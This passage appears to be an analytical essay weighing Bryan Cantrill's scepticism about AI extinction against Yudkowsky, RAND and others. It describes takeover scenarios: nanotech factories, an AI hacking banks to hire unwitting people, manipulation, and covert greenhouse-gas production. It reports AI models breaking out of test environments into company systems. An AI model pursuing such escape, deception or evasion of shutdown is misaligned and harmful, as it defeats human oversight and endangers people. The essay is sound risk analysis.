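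In June 2023, Cantrill and Leventhal asked to see AIs help engineers before anyone worried about becoming obsolete. Cantrill says AI now helps a great deal with software but hardly at all with hardware. He hasn't said whether that meets the challenge, or how much help would make him reconsider.

Cantrill also hasn't answered the argument about faster experiments. In a passage from September 2026 that Willison quoted, he complained that accounts of how AI could kill everyone rely on "hand-wavy extrapolation into the future". That is a fair criticism of the assumption that AI will speed up every experiment a thousandfold, but it doesn't address the more modest version of the argument, in which the gain depends on how many benches and technicians the AI can use.

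Cantrill came closest to the subject when someone at Jane Street asked about building things quickly to see how they break. He replied that Oxide now makes small throwaway boards, each to test a single idea, and regretted not having made more of them sooner. He said it had never been easier to build hardware. One colleague sent a design to PCBWay, which makes circuit boards to order, 11 hours after having the idea for the board. Cantrill was advising human engineers and did not discuss whether an AI could design and order such boards itself.

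## Does the danger depend on nanotechnology or any other weapon?

Even if AI can never build hardware without people, Cantrill's conclusion about extinction also depends on the premise that an AI would have to engineer a new weapon before it could kill everyone. His critics reject this premise because they think the danger lies in what a superintelligence would want, and they offer the weapons in their stories only as examples.

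### The weapons in Cantrill's talk

Cantrill spent only a few minutes on weapons in 2023. He left nuclear weapons to the people who already worry about them. He recommended *Biohazard*, a book about the Soviet bioweapons programme, to anyone who imagines that a new bioweapon would be easy to make. The Soviet example both supports and weakens his argument, because the programme needed an enormous organisation but did produce weapons.

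Cantrill was most scornful about molecular nanotechnology, which he had once been enthusiastic about. As a young technologist he read a book about it before realising that nobody had built any of what it described. He urged worried listeners to read the debate between Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. Smalley asked what chemistry the tiny machines Drexler proposed would use. Living cells already build things molecule by molecule, but they need water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Machines that worked dry would need a chemistry that nobody had developed. Drexler replied that the machines would push reactive molecules together mechanically, without needing anything like a cell's enzymes. The two men never agreed, and neither could point to a working machine. The lack of one is a good reason to treat the technology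 as speculative, though it doesn't show that nobody could ever build it.

Cantrill also said that an AI's lack of arms and legs becomes "really load-bearing" if it wants to kill every human.

### What nanotechnology does in the opposing argument

The best-known nanotechnology story comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*. An AI gets online, orders biological materials by email, and persuades an unwitting person to combine them into a microscopic factory. The factory's products spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well, perhaps by a method no human has thought of.

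Yudkowsky also lists dangerous systems that would not need nanotechnology. One could take over enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Another could manipulate people so well that any two-way contact with them would make it dangerous. Refuting the nanotechnology scenario would not refute these. But that scenario is more than an example, because it continues until everyone is dead, whereas the hacking and manipulation scenarios stop once the AI has become powerful. Without nanotechnology, the argument needs another account of how the AI would kill everyone.

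Yudkowsky's deeper worry is that people will have to get a dangerous AI right on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Cantrill defines engineering as learning from failure, so he should find this worrying if he accepts that such an AI is possible. But the AI would face the same difficulty, because a failed attack would warn people. It would have to develop its weapon in secret and could hardly test it at full scale. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to learn from much less evidence than humans need, but Oxide's bugs are a reason to doubt that this would always be enough.

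Other advocates state the danger without mentioning a weapon. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity?*, Shapira (2026) defended three claims against challengers at a conference in June. He argued that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that developers will not align the first ones, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they did. In his 2025 reply to Cantrill, Shapira left extinction risk and predictions about AI to the final seven minutes or so, and his episode notes do not mention a weapon either. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it with "anything remotely like modern methods".

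### Acting without a body

An AI with no physical means of doing harm could pay people to act for it. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire whomever it needed. Its employees would not have to know who they were working for.

Nintil's long blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* considers an AI without advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement, radical scientific discoveries, or persuasion beyond the ability of the best human con artist. This AI can do any mental task that a person can, but 100 times faster, with a better memory and better plans. The essay argues that it would still be dangerous because it could hack, bribe and impersonate people over the internet. The essay assumes from the start that the AI has a harmful goal, so it responds to Cantrill's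 point about weapons but gives no reason to expect misalignment.

One of the essay's examples supports Cantrill's point that intelligence is not enough. The same AI could do nothing of interest in the Amazon jungle, and it might not have managed much in 17th-century London. It would be powerful today because modern society supplies much of what intelligence alone lacks. People have connected so much to the internet, and they often deal with strangers through a screen.

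An AI that killed everyone could no longer rely on people to do its physical work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, points out that an AI, unlike humans, needs a constant supply of electricity. To outlast humanity, it would need machines that could run power stations, make computer chips and repair one another. This is a better argument from AI's lack of arms and legs than the one Cantrill made on stage. But lacking such machines would not stop an AI that did not care about surviving or misjudged what it needed.

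### Can anyone test the claim?

Some advocates say we can predict that a much smarter opponent will win, but not how. They usually compare it to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A grandmaster may be baffled by its moves and still be sure of losing. But people have seen AlphaGo win under fixed rules, and they have no such evidence about a conflict between an AI and humanity. Nintil adds that people roughly know the laws of physics and can foresee much of what a hostile AI would try, such as acquiring resources and protecting itself.

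*When discussing AI doom barriers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, usefully distinguishes how a superintelligence would do something from how it could. Nobody can be expected to know what it would do, but someone who says it could kill everyone should be able to describe one plausible way. A commenter on the Observatory's post similarly complained that it had not named a strategy the sceptics had missed. If advocates drop each scenario as soon as someone refutes it and never lower their estimate, their claim really is untestable.

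The abilities an AI would need are easier to check, because researchers can measure them without knowing what weapon it might choose. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several that would have to improve greatly, including long-term planning, hiding actions and resisting shutdown. The article also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report described current systems as incapable of causing a loss of human control. If these abilities stopped improving, people with a high p(doom) would have a reason to lower it.

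### The reply to Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon announced on 7 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of researching how to train AI models there and, before that, at OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted his warning about superhuman systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. The figure was Hubinger's, but Cantrill attributed it to both men in *The contagion of fear*.

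Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that employees are more concerned the more senior they are. He was speaking for himself and not the company, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Cantrill called the claims "ghoulish" and pointed out that they implied a newborn had a greater than 10% chance of dying because of AI before middle school. He complained that Coxon had mentioned attacks on infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would happen. He then made his own case, about robots, permission and evidence.

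Cantrill wrote that believers like to say "robots will do this!", but that robots cannot do the work today and seem unlikely to in time for these forecasts. This is a fair reply to the claim that it would happen "overnight", since experiments in the physical world take time. It only partly answers the objection, because neither September post discusses an AI that hires or deceives people. He also gave no evidence about how quickly robots are improving.

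Cantrill argued next that machines have only as much agency in the physical world as humans permit, because engineers build physical systems with human accountability and control. Events that summer had already made this claim look too confident. Marks pointed to models from several developers that, without being asked, had broken out of secure test environments and into the systems of real companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. In *Fool's Expertise*, two weeks later, Cantrill dismissed OpenAI's part in this as a "pedestrian failure of containment". He may be right about the cause, but such mistakes are common. Bugs just as small nearly ruined Oxide's product, though excellent engineers had designed it, and the systems meant to contain an AI will have bugs like these too.

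In his third reply, Cantrill cited Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he placed the burden of proof on those who raise the alarm. It is reasonable to ask anyone who announces a 10% chance of extinction for their reasons. Hubinger gave his figure as a personal opinion, and a 2022 survey that Nolan cites doesn't provide a method for estimating the risk either. The typical machine learning researcher surveyed gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but a 10% chance when the question specified a loss of control. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the answers seem to have depended on the wording.

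Cantrill's claim that the risk is "de minimis" also needs evidence. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, so the chance would have to be very small to count as de minimis. He has never said how small he thinks it is or how he would estimate it. Sagan's rule gives the public a reason not to believe Hubinger's number, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible.

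### The rule about expertise

In *Fool's Expertise*, Cantrill discusses Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. In 2016 Hinton predicted that radiology would disappear by 2021 and said that nobody should train as a radiologist. According to Cantrill, Hinton was wrong because he knew about computers that interpret images but had not asked what else radiologists do. Cantrill thinks people who predict extinction make the same error on a larger scale. He wrote that understanding one link in the long chain of causes behind a catastrophe does not mean understanding the whole chain. The causes come from different fields, which is why American accident investigators send a team of varied specialists to a crash.

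The science writer Philip Ball was also dismayed that so few people had questioned the alarm. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he blamed the prevailing assumption that the people who make a technology must know best. He reported that Hinton had called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC. But according to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", so he claims less authority on the numbers than Cantrill accuses him of.

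Under the rule, AI researchers are still the right people to ask whether an AI is likely to develop goals its developers did not intend, which is the question that matters most to the critics. Cantrill set that question aside in 2023, and neither September post addresses it.

The rule also limits Cantrill, who described his rebuttal as coming from his own "narrow" field, building computers. He has a partial defence, because someone who predicts a catastrophe has to be right about every step, while a critic needs to refute only one. If every route to extinction required an AI to build new hardware, his experience would count against all of them. But it would not apply to a plan that relied on hired people or a pathogen, and there he has no more authority than Coxon.

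He partly made up for this by recommending specialists. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND interviewed 11 colleagues, six of them in biotechnology, for their report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The three deliberately left out AI experts because they wanted to find out what an AI would need to be able to do, without predicting whether it ever would.

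Vermeer summarised the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. This is a better reason to discount nuclear weapons as a means of extinction than the one Cantrill gave, because it holds even if the safeguards fail. But the team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although isolated communities would be hard to reach. It also found that an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable with certain greenhouse gases if it got industry to produce enormous quantities of them without being detected. Those gases already exist, so this would not require a new invention.

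To succeed, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade humans to help it, and the ability to keep operating without them. Vermeer considers this immensely difficult, but he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes shutting down AI development and supports safety research. Like Cantrill, he finds that extinction would be hard to bring about, but his "not absurd" implies a much higher risk than Cantrill's "de minimis".

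### What biosecurity experts think

Cantrill asked to hear from a biologist in July 2026, on his podcast episode with Willison. He said the subject bothered him because it "leaves so much to the imagination that we insert with fear". In September he told readers to listen to experts on making viruses and hear why "they think that the fears are misplaced". Some of these experts do think so, but not all.

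Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity* reports more reassuring views from interviews with people who have spent decades in laboratories. They say bioweapons are rare because they are hard to make and because nobody can aim or time them. AI makes some steps easier, but it also helps with bombs and cyberattacks, so it has not yet done much to shift attackers toward bioweapons. The difficulty of making them supports Cantrill's suspicion that outsiders underestimate the work. Poor aim and timing are less reassuring if the attacker is an AI that wants everyone dead, since it would not mind a weapon that spreads out of control. Olvera also warns that robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs. Even the specialists are unsure how many people have that skill now. When two of them estimated how many Americans could misuse a virus's genome, one said tens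 of thousands and the other said fewer than a hundred.

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist with a doctorate in machine learning for biostatistics, is more worried. Wiblin (2026) introduced an interview with him by citing a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, on which AI models scored 45% and leading human virologists scored 22%, even within their own specialities. This result challenges Cantrill's claim that intelligence alone cannot troubleshoot. But the test required no laboratory work, and answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying one out. Moulange told Wiblin that he was deeply concerned about AI helping even a state such as Russia to make something worse than nature has produced. He was talking about people using AI, who can do the physical work themselves.

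### Handing over control

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that existing trends and incentives could lead to catastrophe without an attack, a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill more and more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, who will slowly lose the means to object.

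*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while human power declines. This assumption is questionable because making advanced chips depends on some of the economies and institutions that would be decaying.

Losing control is also different from extinction. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Observatory argues that the difference matters little, since an AI in control could kill everyone at any time. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. But Germany already had an army in the Netherlands, and the Dutch survived the occupation. An AI in control would still need a reason to kill everyone or let them die. People use p(doom) for both loss of control and extinction, so two people who each say 10% may disagree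 about the chance of extinction.

Cantrill has not answered the argument about gradual disempowerment. His remark that machines have only the agency humans permit comes closest, but in this scenario humans permit every step. He could reply that humans can also withdraw their permission. His own account of IBM in wartime shows how hard withdrawing it may be when a government needs a company's help. It would be even harder for a government that could not run its army or collect its taxes without AI.
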